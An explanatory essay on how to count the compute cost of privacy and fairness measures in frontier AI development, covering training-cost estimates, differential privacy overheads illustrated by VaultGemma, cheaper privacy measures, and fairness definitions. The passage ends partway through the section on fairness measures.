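# Whether the compute cost of privacy and fairness measures should be counted in the economics of frontier AI development

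## What compute overhead is and where it can be counted

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop or run an AI model. It is a very large expense for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Privacy measures keep a model from revealing information about the people in its training data, and fairness measures find or reduce unjustified differences in how a model treats groups or individuals. The extra calculation a measure requires is its compute overhead. Some measures multiply the compute needed for training, while others add almost nothing. Whether to count the overhead depends on the purpose of the count.

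### The unit and the formula

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A training run adjusts a language model's parameters, the large set of numbers that make up the model. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge collection of text. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, describes post-training as a set of techniques that can improve reasoning or keep a model from responding to users in malicious ways. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

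A short formula approximates the compute of pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and it fits models that use all their parameters on every token.

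*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim et al., 2022) reports that the team that trained Noor, an Arabic language model, used this formula to budget its runs in advance. The largest version had 13 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens, so C = 6 × 13 billion × 150 billion, or about 1.17 × 10²² FLOP. The team's software sustained around 100 trillion FLOP per second, evidently on each chip, so the run would take roughly 32,500 chip-hours.

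### Overhead needs a baseline

Overhead is the extra compute that a measure requires, divided by the compute of the model or run without it. The divisor is called the baseline, and the same extra compute gives very different percentages against different baselines.

Suppose the Noor team had added a fairness step that trained the 13-billion-parameter model on another 1.5 billion tokens. The step would use 1% as much compute as the pretraining run, or 20% if the team tried twenty versions before keeping one. For a developer whose final training runs use a tenth of its research and development (R&D) compute, the same work would be 0.1% of all R&D compute for the version it kept and 2% for all twenty. Each of these figures is correct, but a reader learns very little from one of them without its baseline.

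A privacy or fairness measure can increase the compute a model needs, weaken the model, or both. DP-SGD, the standard way to train with a mathematical privacy guarantee, tends to do both because it limits each example's influence on the model and then adds random noise. An analyst can express the lost performance as compute overhead by estimating how much additional compute would bring the model back to the baseline's performance. This works only if more compute can close the gap, which it may not when the shortage is of data.

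FLOP counts omit staff time and delay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that R&D staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four large models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attached a similar caveat to its own figures on safety work, saying that compute is an imperfect measure because some of that work relies more on human expertise.

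Delay can be the most expensive of all. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI chips lose about 28% of their value in a year because better chips arrive, so a cluster that sat idle for three months would lose nearly 8%. They put the purchase price of the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at $800 million. Three idle months would therefore have cost around $60 million, compared with their estimate of $40 million for the training run. This is an upper limit, since a real developer would give the chips other work. Still, a privacy review that uses no compute could in principle cost more than a measure that doubles the compute of a step in post-training.

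### What published cost estimates contain

Public estimates of what a model cost nearly always start from the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Cottier and colleagues priced 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. Their preferred method multiplies the chip-hours of the final run by the value a chip loses per hour, then adds the cost of energy. It gave $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and showed costs growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A simpler method, which multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices, gave costs about twice as high on average. For four models they also included staff costs and the compute for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

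Their data stop at the end of 2023, and the growth has continued. Epoch AI's modelling shows the cost of final training runs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

None of these estimates lists privacy or fairness separately. Whether a total includes their overhead depends on how it was calculated. An estimate based on chip-hours counts all the work the chips did, including any protective work. An estimate based on C = 6ND includes only overhead that adds parameters or tokens, so it would miss a privacy method that made each token slower to process. A multiplier for experiments covers trials of protective measures only because it covers all experiments.

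The newest estimates use a conversion from FLOP to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, give it as:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the Noor run above would cost about $14,000 to $66,000 on Nvidia H800s, their standard chip. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. A protective step that relies on it therefore makes up a larger share of the dollar cost than of the FLOP.

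Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on compute. The most recent estimate to separate final runs, other R&D and inference covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and, on Epoch's reading, $2 billion for research. Epoch estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released cost roughly $0.5 billion, or 7% of all compute spending. Other R&D took about 66% and inference 26%. The documents contained projections for the last quarter of the year, and the inference figure presumably leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

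Denain and Wu later repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute. Anthropic's figures are newer and come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and from estimates based on that filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

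| Developer and period | R&D compute | Final runs as share of R&D | Inference for users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | outside the estimate | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | outside the estimate | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, with internal use | undisclosed | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion of free use | Tom's Hardware |

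Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it allocates the cost. Only a coarse split is available for OpenAI in 2025, with R&D and inference taking roughly equal shares, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The shares in the table imply that R&D spending was four to ten times the cost of the final runs, well above the multiplier that Cottier and colleagues used. Part of the gap arises because their multiplier covers the development of one model, while Denain and Wu's ratio covers all of a company's research in a year, including models that were never released. Denain and Wu also measure dollars, and experiments probably get fewer FLOP per dollar because chips sit idle between them.

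The choice of scope can reverse a ranking of models by compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. Similarly, an overhead that is large relative to the final run can be small relative to the whole development programme, and a measure that took a long search to get right can appear to need little compute if only its last version is counted.

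### Four places to count it

Overhead can be counted in four places: published cost estimates, models of competition between developers, safety budgets, and the compute thresholds that bring a model under a law or guideline. Because these serve different purposes, the right way to treat the same overhead can differ between them.

If a privacy measure raises training compute by 10% without changing the model's capabilities, a cost estimate should include that 10% because it records the resources used. In a model of competition, the difference between rivals matters more. If a law requires every developer to accept the same 10% increase, the gap between leader and follower may hardly change, but a developer that adopts the measure alone bears the whole disadvantage.

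Whether spending belongs in a safety budget depends on whether it reduces the kind of harm the budget exists to reduce. That depends in turn on what belongs to the safety tax, the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. Compute thresholds have a different aim. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as a first filter for finding general-purpose models that may be risky enough to deserve scrutiny, and describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. A run that crosses the threshold only because protective measures added 10% to its compute would get that scrutiny without being any more capable, though whether the laws count that 10% is a separate question.

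### Should cost estimates show the overhead separately?

Since the developer spent the compute, the total should include it. The harder question is whether it deserves a line of its own.

Without a separate figure for this overhead, nobody outside the company can check whether privacy is ruinously expensive or cheap. The usual spending categories don't provide one. Epoch AI, for example, sorts company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else. Even a small overhead can now be a large sum. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, so a measure that took 1% of it would cost close to $100 million a quarter.

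Only developers can give an authoritative figure for compute overhead. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, and interviewed developers. It found that companies give cost disclosures low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depends on them.

The record-keeping looks feasible. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the R&D compute of one model, Moshi, by pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning. Anthropic has sorted compute by purpose, and Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute in a sample week in July 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every company log each workload with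 its chip-hours, type, model and data, and publish the split between capabilities work and everything else.

The first objection to this is that the errors in compute estimates can be larger than the overhead. The Noor example varied almost fivefold with ordinary assumptions about utilisation and price. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only place the additional training between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Even with strong audits, Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% when companies have reason to cheat. An overhead of 1% or 2% is too small to detect among errors of that size. The objection is strongest against outside estimators, though. A developer can run the same job with and without the measure on the same chips, and price cancels out of the resulting ratio.

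Often there is no such pair of jobs to compare. Nobody trains a frontier model twice to find the overhead of a protective measure, so researchers have to estimate it from smaller runs, and it may change with scale. Joint costs, where the same compute provides both protection and capability, are harder still to measure. A round of post-training can make a model both less biased and more useful, and no measurement can separate the compute spent on each. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic's 6% figure counts it as capability. Counting it as safety would have given a higher figure from the same logs. Post-training also tends to consist of many small jobs (runs of under one GPU-year, a year's work for a single chip, made up 60% of Moshi's post-training compute). Someone has to label these jobs, and a company that wants to look responsible has a motive to label doubtful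 ones as protective.

A line item for compute could also mislead readers by giving a precise figure that omits most of a privacy method's burden. If the method's main drawback is a weaker model, or six months of an engineering team's time, readers could mistake a reported compute overhead of 3% for the whole burden.

These objections count more against requiring a single figure than against itemising. Where a measure is separable and the developer has a real baseline, such as from smaller-scale runs with and without a privacy method, it should publish the ratio, the baseline and any loss of performance together. Outside estimators should leave the overhead in their totals and say which parts their method would miss. For post-training that serves several purposes, the developer can publish a range, with the low end counting only work done purely for protection and the high end counting all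 the work that contributed to it.

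## How much compute privacy protection adds

Removing duplicate text from the training data is a privacy measure that can save compute, but training a model from scratch with differential privacy (DP) can take over twenty times as much compute as ordinary training. DP is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what a computation outputs. No measure that takes less compute provably limits what a finished model can reveal about its entire training set.

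### What the guarantee means

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training involves randomness, so each dataset could lead to many different models. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outcomes:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and smaller values give more privacy. The other term, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit. Developers often set it near one divided by the number of records.

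Suppose a model trained without a certain person's record would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing their phone number. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the record could raise that chance to at most 7.4 in 1,000. With ε = 10, the factor is over 22,000, so the formula sets no limit in this example. A large ε may still have some practical value. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work where an ε above 1,000 still helped against attacks that try to reconstruct training examples.

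The developer chooses whether a "record" is a passage of text, a document or everything one user wrote. If a person's details appear in k records, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to roughly kε. An ε of 2 per passage therefore becomes roughly 20 for someone who appears in ten passages.

### Training with noise

Models normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the model's error. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

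1. Sample a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every number in the average.
6. Update the model with the noisy average, then start again with a new batch.

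Clipping limits how much any example can affect an update, and the noise hides what influence remains. The noise has a standard deviation of σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping limit, and B is the batch size. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, and the developer picks a σ large enough to keep the total within the privacy budget.

The privacy guarantee depends on random sampling, which keeps outsiders from knowing which batches contained a given example. Many researchers shuffle their data into fixed batches instead, since this is easier and the model comes out about as good. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAX-Privacy*, which describes Google's software library for DP training, that this invalidates the guarantee. They also warn that mistakes are hard to notice, because a faulty implementation usually trains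 smoothly and gives a more accurate model than a correct one. Checking for them takes expert time.

### What clipping costs

Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient, but ordinary training never computes those gradients separately, because the chip sums over the batch as it multiplies matrices. The naive method stores every example's gradient, which means storing a trillion numbers for 1,000 examples and a billion parameters.

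Faster methods compute only the length of each example's gradient, using one backward pass through the model. They then scale down the error of any example whose gradient is too long and run a second backward pass to get the update. A backward pass accounts for about four of the six operations in the formula C = 6ND, so a full second pass would raise the FLOP count by about two-thirds, from six operations to about ten.

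Memory is also a problem. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), mostly Meta researchers, show that the best exact clipping methods need extra memory proportional to the batch size times the square of the text length or of the layer width, whichever is smaller. Text length and layer width have both grown in recent models. The researchers' alternative estimates the gradient lengths from random samples. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on long texts, this method cut memory by up to 40% and halved the compute for the largest layer, and the model performed as well as with exact clipping.

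Other implementations compute many separate gradients in parallel and avoid the second pass. McKenna, Huang and colleagues argue that clipping and noise then add only a little simple arithmetic, so 6ND remains a fair estimate of the FLOP. The chips may still run more slowly, so chip-hours are a better measure of this part of the overhead.

The slowdown from private training depends heavily on the software. On a single consumer graphics card, transformers (the usual design for language models) with about 1 million to 100 million parameters trained at 62% to 75% of normal speed with JAX-Privacy, which means 33% to 61% more time. State-space models, another design for text, ran at 80% to 100% of normal speed, while image networks ran at half speed or less. In *FlashDP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached 90% of normal throughput when pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four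 Nvidia A100 chips. Their method clips each layer's gradient separately and computes each gradient only once.

DP-SGD is much slower with less careful software. In tests on image models, *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024) found that unoptimised DP-SGD took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long as ordinary training for one family of models and 4 to 8 times as long for another. Better clipping code removed most of the difference. In a recent test on language models, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applied off-the-shelf DP-SGD to a kind of post-training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A model with 3 billion parameters took six times as long to train as it did without DP.

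None of these measurements comes from a model near frontier size. Frontier models are too big for one chip, so developers split them across many. *Private Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a common framework for doing this does not work with per-example clipping, so each chip had to hold the whole model. Even at 3 billion parameters, this took more than 80 gigabytes per chip. This is probably an engineering problem, since Google has used JAX-Privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters across thousands of machines.

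### Large batches and small models

The noise adds much more compute than clipping, which slows training by 10% to 60%. The noise in the averaged gradient is σC/B, so doubling the batch halves it if σ stays the same. Developers who train with DP therefore use very large batches. Without DP, adding examples to a batch beyond a certain size does little for the model, so much of this compute would be wasted.

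Larger batches eventually stop helping under differential privacy too. A larger batch averages the noise over more examples, but it also gives each example a higher chance of selection, so the developer has to raise the noise multiplier σ to stay within the same privacy budget. Past a certain batch size, the two effects cancel.

Adding noise also hurts larger models more. Clipping limits a gradient's length to C whatever the model's size, but step 5 adds noise to every parameter. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger receives ten times as much noise relative to C. Larger models can still learn more from each example, so the best size balances that gain against the added noise.

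McKenna, Huang and colleagues measured this balance by training BERT models, an older type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 levels of noise, plus runs with none. They then fitted a function to the results to predict a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, the number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size.

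The ratio let the researchers train with batches of only 1,024 examples throughout, then calculate how large a batch would produce each noise level under a given privacy budget. This took far less compute than training with huge batches, but it assumed that batch size itself makes little difference. Their checks showed that this assumption was not quite true. At higher noise levels, very small batches gave lower loss than large ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

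With differential privacy (DP), the best model size for a given amount of compute was usually at least ten times smaller than without it. At 10²² FLOP, the best private model had around 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for a non-private one. Private models also needed far more text for their size. With privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20.

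Developers can waste a lot of compute by configuring private training badly. The researchers compared their recommended settings with three plausible ways to spend 10¹⁹ FLOP, including one that roughly follows the rules for ordinary training. The recommended settings matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and in other comparisons the saving exceeded a factor of 100. These savings are relative to badly configured private runs, so they don't show how private training compares with ordinary training.

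### Where more compute stops helping

Extra compute often can't restore the performance a model loses under differential privacy (DP). For each combination of dataset size and privacy budget, McKenna, Huang and colleagues estimated the amount of compute beyond which adding more barely reduces the model's loss. Some of their results are below.

| Sequences in the dataset (one per person) | ε | Compute where gains level off | Best loss | Best model size |
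|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 5.89 | 4.6 million parameters |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.81 | 49 million |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.15 | 70 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.26 | 130 million |

At ε = 1, ten times as much data raises the useful amount of compute by a factor of nearly 140. With 10 million sequences, loosening ε from 1 to 4 raises it tenfold. A developer with a fixed dataset and a strict privacy budget soon reaches a point where more compute will not improve the model, even though more data would allow a much lower loss.

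This makes DP training at frontier scale far from feasible for now. McKenna, Huang and colleagues estimate that the best use of DP for a model with a billion parameters would involve data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ FLOP. Under ordinary scaling rules, about 2 billion examples could support a model with 20 billion parameters.

### VaultGemma

Google tested these predictions at a larger scale with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Google described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives enough detail to work out the compute. Google trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier Gemma 2 27B, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

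Each update used an average of 517,989 sequences, and there were 100,000 updates:

517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens

C = 6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Google trained for about four passes over the data. Each of its 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. Random sampling produces batches of varying size, so Google filled the remaining space with dummy examples, which took up less than 2% of the batch.

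A run of this size would cost roughly $0.4 million to $1.8 million at the prices and utilisation Denain and Wu assume, although Google used its own chips instead of the Nvidia chips in their calculation. The table compares it with three baselines.

| Baseline without DP | Compute | VaultGemma's compute as a multiple | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1B model, one pass over the same 13 trillion tokens | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP | 4.1 | 310% |
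| Gemma 3 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 26.5 | 2,550% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, a model of similar ability | below 10²³ FLOP | more than 3.2 | more than 220% |

Comparing against one pass over the same data isolates the effect of repetition. This baseline makes the compute added by DP look smaller, because a developer not using DP would be unlikely to train so small a model on so much text. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a 1B model 20 billion tokens, and VaultGemma used over 2,600 times as many. However, developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models take less compute to run.

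Gemma 3 1B is a better guide to current practice. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens for the model. Google also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in the table excludes the teacher's compute. If the teacher had 27 billion parameters and processed every token once, it would have used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the multiple would fall from 26.5 to about 2.7. Whether to include the teacher's compute is a joint-cost problem, since one teacher can be used to train several small models.

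The equal-ability baseline, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* says only that GPT-2's training compute was below 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, because a model of GPT-2's size would have had to process 11 trillion tokens to reach 10²³, almost as many as Google used for Gemma 2 27B five years later. If GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens, VaultGemma used about 350 times its compute.

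These multiples leave out any slowdown from clipping. A slowdown like the one JAX-Privacy showed for small transformers would raise the 26.5 to between 35 and 43 in chip time. They also leave out the search for good settings, in which Google trained seven versions at different learning rates for each configuration it tested. The multiples also may not hold for a larger model. Multiplying the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4 by 26.5 would give over $1 billion, but a bigger private model would also need more data or a looser privacy budget. The right baseline depends on what the safety tax is meant to measure.

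### What VaultGemma got for its compute

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2 on standard tests. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the test names come from Google's model card on Hugging Face.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
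| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that DP training now gives results comparable to those of non-private models from about five years ago. That is a fair rough summary but a little generous, since GPT-2 averages 46% on the six tests both models took, against 43% for VaultGemma. VaultGemma's ARC-C score is also barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though GPT-2 oddly beats even Gemma 3 on that test, so its scores warrant some caution. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which depends on recalling specific facts.

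In return for the extra compute, Google found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised its training text. It took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. It counted both exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some training text in the same test.

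The test covers only one kind of attack, but the guarantee covers every kind. Its main weakness is that it protects individual sequences rather than each person's data as a whole. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma will respond much like a model that never trained on that sequence, but the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many. Google split long documents into several sequences and gave higher-quality sources more weight, so a document could appear up to seven times. At ε = 2 per sequence, the combined budget for seven appearances is 14, which allows the document to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to roughly 1.2 million (e¹⁴). Someone whose details appear widely on the web therefore gets little formal protection. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers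 can tell which data belongs to whom.

### Privacy and invented facts

Some of the harm DP does to a model may not show up in the loss. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DP makes models hallucinate, or state false information. The models wrote Wikipedia articles from a title, and another language model checked each individual claim against the real article.

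VaultGemma did worse than every non-private Gemma model tested. On articles about AI, 43% of its claims were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B. On science articles, the figures were 40% and 50%. GPT-2 scored 39% on the science articles, about the same as VaultGemma, even though the articles date from after GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Differences in size and training recipe might explain some of the gap between the Gemma models. For example, Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters.

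A second experiment avoids that problem by fine-tuning the same 6-billion-parameter model with and without DP. On the AI articles, 38% of claims were correct without DP, 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at ε = 8. The model scored 33% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it appears to have learned nothing useful about these subjects. The drop at ε = 16 was statistically significant on the science articles but not on the AI articles. Five graduate students who checked a sample of claims by hand also found more errors with DP.

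DP should stop a model from learning rare facts, since it protects facts that appear in a single record. Ramesh and colleagues found that the models also replaced these facts with false ones. They suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Rare facts are affected most, and the same effect on rare examples can reduce accuracy for minority groups. In a small test with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε of 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass over the data.

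Models fine-tuned with DP often predicted text slightly better than the non-private model but got more facts wrong. Ordinary measures of training quality miss these errors, so a developer that adds compute until the loss matches the baseline might still release a less truthful model and underestimate the overhead.

### Cheaper measures and their gaps

Developers can protect privacy in other ways that use far less compute, including removing duplicates and personal data from the training data, using differential privacy only in fine-tuning, and confidential computing.

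Models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) planted test strings in fine-tuning data and then tried to extract them. In one of the four models, the attack recovered 47% of strings that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. Removing duplicates reduces this risk and can also reduce compute. The search for matching text mostly runs on ordinary processors. Pretraining compute is proportional to the number of tokens (C = 6ND), so a developer that removes 10% of its tokens saves 10% of that compute, unless it replaces them with other text.

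Deduplication gives no privacy guarantee, however. A model can memorise a string that appears only once in its training data, and software that looks for copies will miss a home address that appears on ten differently worded pages. Deduplication can also reduce quality, since some developers repeat their best documents on purpose, as Google did for VaultGemma.

Filtering personal data means searching the training text for things like phone numbers and identity numbers, then deleting or masking them. Simple pattern matching takes very little compute. A classifier takes more, but still little compared with training. A classifier with n parameters uses about 2n operations to read a token, and training a model with N parameters uses 6N. The overhead of a single pass is therefore n ÷ 3N. With a classifier of 100 million parameters, that is 3.3% for a 1B model and 0.12% for a 27B model. Filtering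 is one of the few privacy measures whose relative overhead shrinks as models grow towards the frontier.

Filters miss some data, though, and they can only look for kinds that someone thought to list. *Gemma 2* (2024) says that Google filtered out "certain personal information or other sensitive data", but doesn't give the compute cost or the error rate. Gemma 2 still reproduced some of its training text in Google's memorisation test. That text may not have been personal, but the result shows that filtering does not stop memorisation.

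Applying DP only during fine-tuning adds little compute because fine-tuning uses little data. Fine-tuning a 1B model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.05% of the pretraining compute of Gemma 3 1B. Even if DP made fine-tuning six times slower, it would take only 0.3% as much chip time as pretraining. The protection can also be strong. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing* recovered none of the planted strings from any of the four models after DP fine-tuning at ε = 5, however often the strings appeared. Clipping without noise was unreliable, and in one model it increased extraction.

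The loss of quality is a bigger problem than the extra compute. In the preference training described above, the private model at ε = 16 picked the better answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the non-private model and 50% for random guessing. DP fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected. If a model memorised someone's address from the web during pretraining, the noise added in fine-tuning does not remove it. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, especially when anyone can download and probe it.

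Protecting only the pretraining data leaves the fine-tuning data exposed. When VaultGemma went through fine-tuning without DP in the same audit, about 45% of the strings that appeared 50 times were recoverable. A developer that wants a guarantee for all its data has to spend the extra compute on DP at every stage that uses sensitive text.

Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it. The hardware encrypts the contents of memory and lets a customer check which software is running before sending any data. This keeps out the cloud provider's staff and other customers who share the machine. The overhead comes largely from encrypting data as it moves between processors, so it is highest for jobs that move a lot of data and do little calculation. This overhead lengthens a training run but leaves its FLOP count almost unchanged. Confidential computing does not stop a model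 trained entirely inside a protected environment from memorising a medical record and revealing it to any user who finds the right prompt.

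## How much compute fairness measures add

Most fairness measures take far less compute than training from scratch with DP. Changing a decision threshold or adding a penalty to the training objective takes almost no extra compute. The overhead becomes large when a method trains the model several times or needs many trial runs to find good settings. Nearly all the published timings come from small models that classify census records or photographs, so figures for frontier language models have to be calculated.

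### What counts as fair

Suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Approved overall | 56% | 38% |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group, and this model misses it by 18 percentage points. The model exactly meets equalised odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and among people who would default (the false positive rate).

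To reach demographic parity by approving more of group B, the lender would need another 18 approvals. Only 6 of the rejected applicants would repay, so at least 12 of the new loans would go bad. The conflict is general. If r is the share of a group that would repay, then:

approval rate = true positive rate × r + false positive rate × (1 − r)

When the share of good applicants differs between groups, a model with the same error rates for every group can also have the same approval rate for every group only if it approves good and bad applicants equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart. A developer therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before anyone can measure how much compute it adds.

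*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that combine group criteria like these with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. These aims can also conflict, because if the lender lowers the cut-off only for group B, two applicants with identical finances can get different decisions.

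A language model that answers open questions makes no single decision to compare across groups, so bias here means that the content, quality or tone of its answers changes without good reason according to the group a question mentions or the group the user seems to belong to. BBQ, a widely used test, asks questions about people in short stories, some of which leave out the fact needed to answer. If a story says only that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old were in a phone shop, and the question is which of them couldn't use the phone, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other versions add the missing fact, and the model should then use it even when it contradicts a stereotype.

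### Where the extra computation comes from

A developer can intervene in the data, the training objective or the outputs, and for language models also in post-training.

Reweighting the data, one of the simplest measures, adds one multiplication per example to training. Each example's weight is the share of its group times the share of its outcome, divided by the share of examples that combine the two. In the lending example, half the applicants are in group B and 45% of all applicants would repay, but only 15% fit both descriptions. A group B applicant who would repay therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 ÷ 0.15 = 1.5. Adding examples takes more compute. If passages about a man or a woman made up 10% of the text and a developer added a gender-swapped copy of each, pretraining would take 10% more compute.

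In the training objective, the developer adds a penalty for unequal treatment:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap between groups

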